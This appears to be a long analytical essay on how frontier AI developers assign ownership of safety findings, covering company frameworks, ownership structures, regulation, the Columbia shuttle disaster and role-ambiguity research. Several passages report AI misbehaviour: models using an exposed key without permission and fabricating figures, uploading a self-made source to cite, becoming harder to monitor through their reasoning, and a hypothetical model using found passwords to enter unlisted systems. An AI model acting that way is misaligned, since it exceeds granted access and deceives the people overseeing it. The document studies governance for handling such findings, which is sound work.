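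OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the idea across a model's life by requiring a safety review before the model moves to each new stage. Determinations from these reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board committee. In the 2025 text, the group reviews the reports for every covered deployment. The newer wording could mean only that routine cases need not go to a senior committee, or that the group will see fewer of the difficult cases. OpenAI will have to clarify this in the rewritten framework.

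Outsiders will soon produce findings at OpenAI as well. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal models, code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. As reported, the agreements cover what the assessors may see and will publish, but not who inside OpenAI has to respond.

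### Anthropic

Anthropic has named two decision-makers, while OpenAI names one. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote up a model's test results in a Capability Report and sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for making the policy work. These two decided whether the model had reached a dangerous threshold and settled any questions about deploying it. The officer also approved relevant training decisions, received reports that staff were breaking the policy, and had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk.

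Anthropic did not say what would happen if the two disagreed. The natural reading is that a release needed approval from both, which would give the officer a veto. How effective that veto is depends on who holds the post. In 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but Kaplan also had his own research to do.

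If the pair decided to deploy, they first had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose directors, so both would know in time to object. The policy gave neither the board nor the trust an explicit right to reverse the decision, although a board can ordinarily instruct its chief executive. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

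In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, built around published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. The new version dropped the policy's best-known commitment, to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

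A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, it loses its influence over how the technology develops, and the world may be no safer. But the change makes things harder for someone raising a safety finding. Under the old pledge, an evaluator who could show that the safeguards were inadequate had also shown what the company must do next. Now somebody has to judge how far ahead Anthropic is. The evaluator has no special knowledge of that, and the chief executive has a great deal at stake in the answer. The pledge was also less firm than it looked, since Anthropic could withdraw it.

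The roles described above come from the 2025 version. A rewrite on this scale could easily have changed who signs what, so the roles are worth checking against the current version before relying on them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names several governance bodies but leaves the division of power among them unclear. Under the second version, when a model approached a danger threshold, a response plan went to suitable governance bodies for approval. The framework gave three internal councils as examples but did not specify whether one was enough or all three had to agree. The third version, introduced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; page last updated April 2026), allows general release only if the safety case is found adequate. This is a real barrier, but the framework leaves that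 finding to whichever governance function is appropriate. It also extends these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" risk level and not to release one that reaches "high". The research or product team reviews the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team can then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta does not identify the members of that team or give anyone a stated right to reverse its decision.

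Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is clearer about who decides than OpenAI's newer document of the same title. The executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving the test results and a recommendation. The delegates might be several levels below the officers. The recommendation has to argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the model can be deployed securely. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. It also refers to internal audit and board oversight, but doesn't describe what either could do about a particular model.

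xAI relies more on numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets pass marks for deployment, one of which is that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty requests on restricted subjects such as biological weapons. It also provides for risk owners, with one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. That is closer to naming an owner than most of its competitors have come. What xAI leaves out is who makes the decision when a model misses the mark, or when it passes and an evaluator still thinks it is dangerous. A pass mark can replace a decider only for the questions that the test asks.

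These companies release models every few months and often revise their policies, so any of these details may be out of date. The table gives the dates of the texts that set out the roles.

| Developer and text | Who produces the finding | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, releases (April 2025) | Staff, in two reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The board "may"; its committee "can review" | Training at Critical level; internal use in part |
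| OpenAI, reinforcement learning (September 2026, being put into effect) | The training team, with a dissenting report from someone else | No separate adviser | Senior research, safety and science leaders, each with a veto | Unclear | Training only |
| Anthropic (May 2025, rewritten February 2026) | Staff, in a Capability Report | Internal and outside experts may comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No explicit right; board and trust informed first | Training; internal use in part |
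| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who test the model | Not stated | The "appropriate" governance body | Not stated | Large-scale internal use for some research risks |
| Meta (2025) | Research or product team | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | An unnamed leadership team | Not stated | Development stops at "critical" |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Unnamed staff, in writing | Executive officers or delegates | Board oversight, with no stated power to reverse | Development pauses if the risk cannot be reduced enough |
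| xAI (2025) | Staff, against set pass marks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mostly deployment |

The column on reversal is the weakest. Chief executives and boards at Meta and Google could still overturn a bad decision, because they have general powers that a safety policy need not repeat. But those powers are little help to an evaluator whose finding has been rejected. The reporting channels that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft describe are mainly for suspected rule-breaking, and a decision-maker who considers a warning and rejects it has probably not broken any rules.

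### An outside score for the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, compared twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. One developer scored 90% for its risk committee but nothing for risk owners. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of these policies on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

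The zero is the most informative of that developer's scores, because whether a policy mentions risk owners is a yes-or-no question. It is also the easiest to improve, since a company could add a list of names in an afternoon without giving those people the time or authority to do the job.

Several of the texts have changed since the researchers scored them. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later and weakened it on stating in advance what would make the company pause development, a point on which the study had already found nearly every company lacking. OpenAI's training guidelines would probably earn it more credit for decision rules, at least for reinforcement learning. Its May 2026 document should do little for its score on ownership, because it names two companies as the owners.

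## How these structures differ from those of other firms

OpenAI and Anthropic have more bodies that could act on a safety finding than an ordinary company does, but few people who must act on one compared with an airline. OpenAI's May 2026 document effectively names a company as the owner of its models' safety risks. If an airline gave its regulator that answer, the regulator would ask for a person's name.

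### An ordinary company and an airline

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive delegates decisions to the managers of each part of the business. Risk staff advise those managers. If a risk officer thinks a product is dangerous and its manager disagrees, the officer can complain to more senior managers, but the complaint usually goes no higher than the chief executive unless a director takes an interest. Courts may make the company pay for harm afterwards, but the law mostly lets the company choose who makes the decisions beforehand.

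Airlines have less choice than AI developers in how they assign responsibility for safety. European Union rules require each airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that its activities are funded and meet the required standard. The American equivalent, the accountable executive, must control the airline's money and staff, and remains ultimately responsible for safety even after delegating the work. A large American airline also needs a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector, or equivalents that the Federal Aviation Administration accepts. It must tell the agency within ten days if one of them leaves, and must identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk.

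The accountable manager cannot tell an engineer that there is no money for a repair, as other managers can, because finding the money is part of the job. Both the regulator and a mechanic who finds a cracked bracket therefore know who has to deal with it.

Giving people named safety roles does not guarantee that anyone listens to them. Boeing employed engineers whom the Federal Aviation Administration had authorised to check designs on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the engineers who responded perceived undue pressure, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months. It is also unclear how much of aviation's safety record is due to accountable managers rather than to better engines and decades of crash investigations.

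Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is probably the closest a frontier developer has come to such a role. But Anthropic created the post voluntarily, and its 2025 policy did not give the officer control of the company's budget.

### The foundation that controls OpenAI

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. Shareholders don't elect them, and the foundation owns only a minority of the shares. Microsoft received a 27% stake when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that control by a minority owner was unusual, and that he expected the foundation's safety committee to play a "pretty active role".

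OpenAI originally wanted a more conventional structure. Its December 2024 plan would have separated the company from the non-profit, which, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain points out, would have concentrated on philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have objected, but they extracted commitments from OpenAI instead. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these commitments. The safety committee owes much of its present position to the two attorneys general.

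OpenAI's framework left it unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee could stop a release without the full board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI resolves this by letting the committee require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions in both development and deployment.

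OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. In an ordinary company, a director who wants to delay a profitable product has to explain how the delay will eventually serve the shareholders.

The chair of OpenAI's safety committee, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has no seat on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives the information it gets. The memorandum required only one other foundation director to be off the company's board within a year. Some of the people meant to restrain the company may therefore also direct it. OpenAI has to train them every year in their duties to each board, and the company's own chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers.

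The memorandum is more binding than the framework because OpenAI cannot end it without California's consent, and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. But OpenAI only has to give notice before changing the committee's authority. The power to halt also specifically covers releases. The broader approval right might well cover a test like the one that reached Hugging Face, but the directors have other jobs and cannot reject a test they don't know about.

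### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. If the chief executive rejected a safety finding, the trustees could persuade the directors to intervene, or replace some of them with directors who might. This would be a slow way to stop a release planned for the following week, although the possibility might make an executive more careful.

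Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, under the prospectus, the company's seven founders would control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC. A majority of the founders would direct all of those votes, so four people could decide most questions that go to shareholders. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven, became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. A compliance officer at an ordinary company would not expect to have that much say in shareholder votes.

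In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that if the trust and the founders disagreed, the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support, and that the trust would run Anthropic only once enough founders had left. The rules were still a plan in late October 2026, when regulators had not yet cleared the share sale, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*.

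### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Other shareholders can raise a safety concern at the annual meeting, but they cannot win a vote that he opposes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted activists on children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

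xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose own stock-market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. The Straits Times contrasts this with Anthropic's plan to spread control among seven people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, stresses the resemblance instead, since only one of Anthropic's five classes of share is for sale to the public.

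A founder with that much power can act on a finding very quickly. Musk could cancel a launch the same day even if the share price fell, whereas the head of an ordinary company might worry about being replaced. But if the founder is unconvinced, no one inside the company can overrule him. An evaluator there needs to know how to get a short meeting with the founder, which isn't shown on an organisation chart.

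### Google's laboratory

Google DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, and Alphabet's two founders hold just over half of its votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence through a legal structure like a non-profit's, and that Google had ended the talks.

Belonging to a larger company probably makes it easier in some ways and harder in others for an AI lab to act on a safety finding. Google earns enough from advertising to delay a model without endangering the company, which might be harder for a developer that depends mainly on model sales. But a new model may also be going into a search engine, a phone and a service for business customers, each with its own managers and launch date. A lab head who wants to delay the model has to disappoint all of those managers, some of whom can appeal to the lab head's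 own boss.

### Public-benefit status

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic has told investors that this duty could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

Public benefit corporation status gives directors a defence if they turn down money for the sake of safety, but it seldom forces them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of others. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A long-serving Anthropic researcher might eventually own enough shares to sue, but this right would not extend to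 people living near a hospital that a model had attacked.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had done so in May 2024, yet the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* still listed it as one in April 2025. If the change went unnoticed for over a year, the status probably did little to reassure anyone.

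### Has unusual ownership protected a safety decision?

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its greatest power and dismissed Sam Altman, alleging that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He returned five days later, and several directors who had opposed him left. Khari Johnson of CalMatters recalls that most employees had threatened to resign unless Altman returned. Staff were also waiting for a share sale that would have valued the company at about $86 billion, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but real authority lay with the people whose departure would have stripped the company of its value.

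This dispute was about trust in a chief executive, not a particular safety finding, and employees might accept a delayed model more readily than the loss of their leader. But the non-profit lost, and this is the clearest public test of control by a non-profit.

The safety committee's record is harder to judge. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. He said the committee could "request delays", which sounds weaker than its power under the memorandum to require safeguards, though he may have been speaking loosely.

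Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* does not mention the committee. The directors may have played no part, or staff may have withheld the model partly because they expected the directors to object. A committee that never uses its veto can still influence what people bring to it, but an outsider could not tell it apart from one that approves everything.

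Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, appealed to the committee and others in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that it agrees with their recommendations on working with outside researchers. The committee has not publicly taken a side.

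Anthropic's trustees are known mainly for choosing directors, including Jay Kreps, who co-founded the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and those appointments fit his description. Anthropic had to consult the trustees before it dropped its pause commitment, but their advice is not public.

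Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a counterexample, though his swift return tends to support Weissman's point. There is no public case at either company of a trust or board committee overruling executives on a safety finding and the decision lasting. This evidence suggests that these bodies give someone with a safety finding another place to be heard, but not protection they can count on.

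The directors on OpenAI's safety committee could still prove the sceptics wrong. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher and one of the Anthropic trust's first trustees, joined the committee in September 2026. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asks the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee could help outsiders do this by publishing how many releases it has delayed, without revealing what was wrong with each model.

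California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The reported claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition rather than for breaking the 2025 memorandum. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

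An attorney general does not work for OpenAI or own its shares, but California has a financial interest in the AI industry's success. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### Safety staff who need the same computers

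Whereas an airline's safety director can assess the fleet without taking much of it out of service, safety staff at frontier AI developers are often researchers who need the same scarce chips that train the next model. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control very advanced systems. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and said they had been struggling for computing power.

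A preliminary safety finding can go unconfirmed for lack of computing time, without anyone rejecting it. A researcher who sees something worrying may ask for a month of computing time to confirm it, and the company may release the model before answering the request. Whoever allocates the chips therefore has real authority over which suspicions become findings, even if no safety framework mentions that role.

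OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Researchers have knowledge that a separate compliance department would lack. Korbak, for example, worked on why OpenAI's newer models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But researchers who are dismissed lose access to the models and usually cannot repeat their experiments elsewhere.

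### Danger before release, and few accidents to learn from

An ordinary manufacturer can concentrate its safety decisions on the launch because its products rarely harm outsiders while still in the laboratory. Frontier developers also need to make safety decisions during internal testing, when their models can already cause harm. ITPro observes that OpenAI's recent incidents came largely from internal evaluations rather than customers' use. California's attorney general counts at least 80 incidents at the company.

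Some incidents began with harmless questions. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was asked to list lakes above a certain size. It worked out the right answer but had to supply a source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet to cite as its source. Another model was looking for earnings figures in a California county and used, without permission, a password-like key it had found exposed online. It failed to find the figures and made them up.

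An AI model can cause harm during testing, before it is released. Findings about this risk need a decision from whoever runs the experiment, because the committee that approves launches may not meet for weeks. Aircraft can also hurt people before they carry passengers, so a manufacturer needs a regulator's permission before a prototype's first flight. Frontier developers generally need no comparable permission to test a model.

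Aviation has a long record of accidents, and designers of large airliners have to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. AI developers have no such record and set their thresholds by what a model can do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example threshold for hacking, which a model crosses if it solves, half the time, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warns that the safeguards it suggests for each level may not be sufficient.

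An executive who wants to release a model can therefore argue that crossing the line means little, and may be right. An airline manager could not easily say that about a kind of crack that had already brought down an aircraft. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, thinks developers should borrow more from aviation and nuclear engineering, which learned from disasters that killed thousands. He calls OpenAI's approach reactive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Developers should be able to adopt those industries' habits of redundancy and planning now, but they cannot rely on accident statistics from aviation or nuclear engineering and should not wait for enough AI disasters to compile their own.

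### Staff shares and stock-market listings

Employees at frontier developers often own shares or options, so a researcher who recommends a long delay may reduce the value of their own savings and their colleagues'. Even if everyone is honest, the people who would have to support an unwelcome decision have a financial reason to hope that the finding is wrong. OpenAI's staff did not support such a decision in 2023. Some have tried to weaken this incentive. For example, Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times.

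A stock-market listing adds outside shareholders, who may sue if a company hides a serious risk. That could bring findings to lawyers and directors sooner, or encourage staff to write less down. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus, an early example of how a safety-minded company addresses investors, plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. He also reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself. A chief executive who has told investors this will find it harder to accept a finding that calls for slowing that work.

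### What the law requires about roles

Regulators have started to ask developers who is responsible for what, though with nothing like the precision of aviation law.

| Rule | What it asks for | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Assign oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance of the gravest risks | Published July 2025 | Voluntary to sign, but a recognised way to meet binding duties |
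| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes internal governance practices | In force since January 2026 | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A framework largely modelled on California's | From January 2027 | Binding |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary |

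The EU code is the most specific. It calls for a board committee or another suitable independent body to oversee the risks, and for executives in charge of activities such as research or products to be responsible for managing them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor that work without also running research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, should check that the arrangement works. A developer that followed the code closely would have several people with a duty to respond to a finding, one of whom had no launch date to meet. The code also calls for adequate resources, including computing power, which addresses the problem that Leike described.

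The EU's AI Act binds developers even if they refuse to sign the code, as Meta did. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act against them on 2 August 2026. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of the document it keeps under the code, so the fuller version may name the people whom the summary omits. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, and an employee with a safety finding may not be able to either.

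California's SB 53 does not prescribe particular roles. It requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices and follow what they publish, and it separately imposes duties such as protecting staff who report dangers. This makes published promises enforceable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. If a framework names the executive who must approve every test, a single missed approval could become a violation. In February 2026, Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating the law with one of its model releases, and that OpenAI rejected the claim.

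The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's, so it may now require less. Illinois's measure, SB 315, may differ from both, so developers should check its text and current status.

The White House Accord has the weakest enforcement of these arrangements, and no court can enforce it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed it on 29 September 2026. According to an Associated Press report that month, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has still had some effect. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its agreements with four outside assessors to its commitments under the accord. Bank regulators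 can fine an individual manager who neglects an assigned duty, but no signatory to the accord faces a comparable penalty for ignoring an assessor's findings.

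## Giving every finding an owner

A law or a code of practice can require a developer to have risk owners, but somebody inside the company still has to assign each finding to a named person. NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows what can happen when nobody does. Capable engineers were working on the right problem, and the agency had a written procedure and a deadline, but no manager was responsible for getting the engineers an answer.

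### The missing photographs of Columbia

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. The next day, engineers reviewing film of the launch saw that a large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact. Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, about getting pictures of the wing in orbit. The military had far better equipment for this than NASA. NASA (2013) notes in a teaching case that formal procedures for requesting such pictures had long existed, though staff had rarely used them. Hale knew the process and agreed to try.

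NASA's procedures required the group analysing the debris strike on Columbia to become a "Tiger Team", with defined roles, checklists and shuttle managers in charge, because the strike fell outside past experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that this did not happen. Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, co-chaired the group, which was called the Debris Assessment Team. No shuttle manager led it or owned its work. The Board describes the team as in "a kind of organizational limbo", with no guidance except that managers expected its results by 24 January.

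The team wanted pictures because it could not determine from its calculations how bad the damage was. Engineers used a formula called Crater, which had been validated in tests for debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but they estimated that the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the formula had overestimated damage in tests. They still needed to know exactly where the foam had hit, because some parts of the shuttle's underside were more vulnerable than others.

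On Sunday 19 January, Rocha emailed an engineering manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and never received an answer. Two days later he asked his own department's management for outside pictures, and a manager at United Space Alliance separately asked a shuttle manager for the same thing. With Page's, that made three requests, each through a different person. Under NASA's agreement with the military, the flight dynamics officer in Mission Control was responsible for starting such a request, but nobody had contacted that officer.

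Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. On 22 January she learned that someone was seeking military pictures, and she asked other managers who needed them. She stopped the request without learning that the Debris Assessment Team needed the pictures. The team finished its analysis without them and reported on 24 January that the damage should not endanger the crew. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

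Nobody can be sure that pictures of the damage would have saved the crew. The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress as much before the Board finished its work, Furniss reported in FlightGlobal. NASA later concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had confirmed the damage early enough, but the rescue would have been risky and nobody had ever tried one.

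Rocha came closest to owning the finding, but his job was to coordinate NASA's engineers, not to get a decision from Ham's team. NASA also had a safety organisation, but its shuttle staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003).

An owner might also have failed to get the pictures. At a meeting on 21 January, Ham said there was not much anyone could do about the foam during the flight. She might have refused even a well-argued request, and NASA did not yet have the formal dissent process it later offered to engineers in Rocha's position. But if there had been an owner, she would at least have known who wanted the pictures and why.

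### Unclear roles and conflicting ones

In *Organizational Stress*, Robert Kahn and colleagues (1964) distinguished role ambiguity from role conflict. Role ambiguity, as they defined it, included not knowing what will follow from one's own actions, while role conflict meant facing incompatible expectations. QIC-WD's research summary *Role Stress* describes ambiguity as a lack of information and conflict as too much contradictory information.

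The Debris Assessment Team had role ambiguity, whereas Ham's problem was closer to role conflict. She was also due to help manage the launch of the next shuttle mission, which NASA would have had to delay if the foam turned out to be a serious problem. NASA was also trying to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent staff a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Board found that most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next mission. A clearer job description would not have helped her, because both missions were her job and NASA would have had to give one of them to somebody else.

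Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970) turned Kahn's ideas into a questionnaire in which employees rate statements such as "I know exactly what is expected of me". Most later studies used it, although critics doubt that it separates role ambiguity from role conflict well. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) cites an analysis which found that people responded more to whether a statement described something stressful or comfortable than to whether it was about ambiguity or conflict.

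### Do people with unclear roles work less well?

The table gives correlations from three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, after correcting for unreliable measurement. *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) drew on 96 articles. *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited* (Tubre and Collins, 2000) used a larger set of studies of job performance, and Gilboa and colleagues later pooled 169 samples covering 35,265 employees. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean that performance falls at a constant rate as the problem grows.

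| Meta-analysis | Measure of performance | Role ambiguity | Role conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Schuler | Objective, such as sales | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Jackson and Schuler | Ratings by others | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Jackson and Schuler | Employees' own ratings | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Tubre and Collins | All measures | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Gilboa and colleagues | All measures | −0.24 | −0.10 |

People with less clear roles perform somewhat worse, but the relationship is weak. A correlation of −0.21 means that role ambiguity is associated with about 4% of the variation in performance. Jackson and Schuler's correlation for objective measures comes from only nine samples, and its margin of error includes zero. The correlation for employees' own ratings is large, probably in part because of how people explain failure. In an experiment by Staw that Jackson and Schuler describe, people who believed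 they had performed poorly were more likely to call the situation ambiguous. Most of the other studies surveyed employees once, so they cannot show whether unclear roles caused poor work or the reverse.

These results only partly carry over to a safety team. Gilboa and colleagues included only studies of individual performance, but a finding can get lost between people who each have a clear job. An evaluator who knows her job is to run tests and a product lead who knows his is to ship might both score well on the questionnaire, while neither takes the failed test to anyone who can act on it. The studies also measured ordinary output, such as sales or supervisors' ratings, which would hardly change if a team handled 99 findings well and lost the one that mattered.

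The effect may be larger in teams. Jackson and Schuler suggest that ambiguity may do more harm in jobs that depend on other people, and Tubre and Collins confirmed that the relationship varies with the type of job. In a 1957 experiment that Jackson and Schuler describe, Smith placed a silent member in groups playing a guessing game. These groups performed worse than groups without one, even when he had warned them that the person was always quiet. The test was small and artificial, but it did measure groups. The research makes it likely that clear roles help a little. The case for naming owners rests more on failures like Columbia and on how little effort it takes to write down a name.

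### A finding nine days before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Larch. Nine days before the release, an evaluator finishes 200 test runs in which Larch does office tasks with its own account and a list of systems it may use. In four of the runs, Larch finds a password in a file and uses it to get into a system not on the list.

Four runs in 200 is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 5%. If customers gave Larch 10,000 similar tasks a day, it might exceed its permissions in anywhere from 50 to 500 of them. The interval accounts only for chance in these tests, not for differences between the tests and customers' tasks. It would also be too narrow if the evaluator had repeated 20 tasks ten times each instead of using 200 different ones.

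A short record gives somebody something to do about a finding. If the evaluator instead posted in a busy channel that Larch shows some worrying behaviour with passwords, several people would probably read the message and agree, but it wouldn't give any of them a task.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 4 of 200 test runs, Larch used a password without permission and entered a system outside its list. |
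| Uncertainty | 2% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 5%. Nobody has checked whether the four runs share a cause, or how closely the tests resemble customers' work. |
| Decision requested | Release Larch as planned, release it without the ability to act in other systems, or postpone the release until a repaired version passes new tests. |
| Owner | Joan Pruitt, evaluations programme manager, who accepted on Monday at 16:10. Her deputy is Karl Voss. |
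| Deadline | Thursday at noon, six days before the release. |

The claim covers only what happened in the tests. The evaluator may suspect that Larch would do the same with customers' payroll systems, but that suspicion belongs under uncertainty until someone tests it. The third line is a request for a choice between actions the company could take. Columbia's engineers asked for pictures, but the managers who handled their requests did not connect the pictures to a decision about whether the shuttle could return safely.

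Pruitt is a better owner than the evaluator or the product lead. The evaluator will be busy finding out what went wrong in the four runs, and the product lead has promised customers a date. Pruitt has time that week and can get a meeting with senior executives. Until she accepts, the evaluator remains the owner, so the finding always has one. Pruitt's job continues after Thursday, until someone has tested any repair the executives order. The deadline leaves three full working days before the release to carry out whatever they decide. The record still needs the decision-maker's name, and choosing that person is a separate problem.

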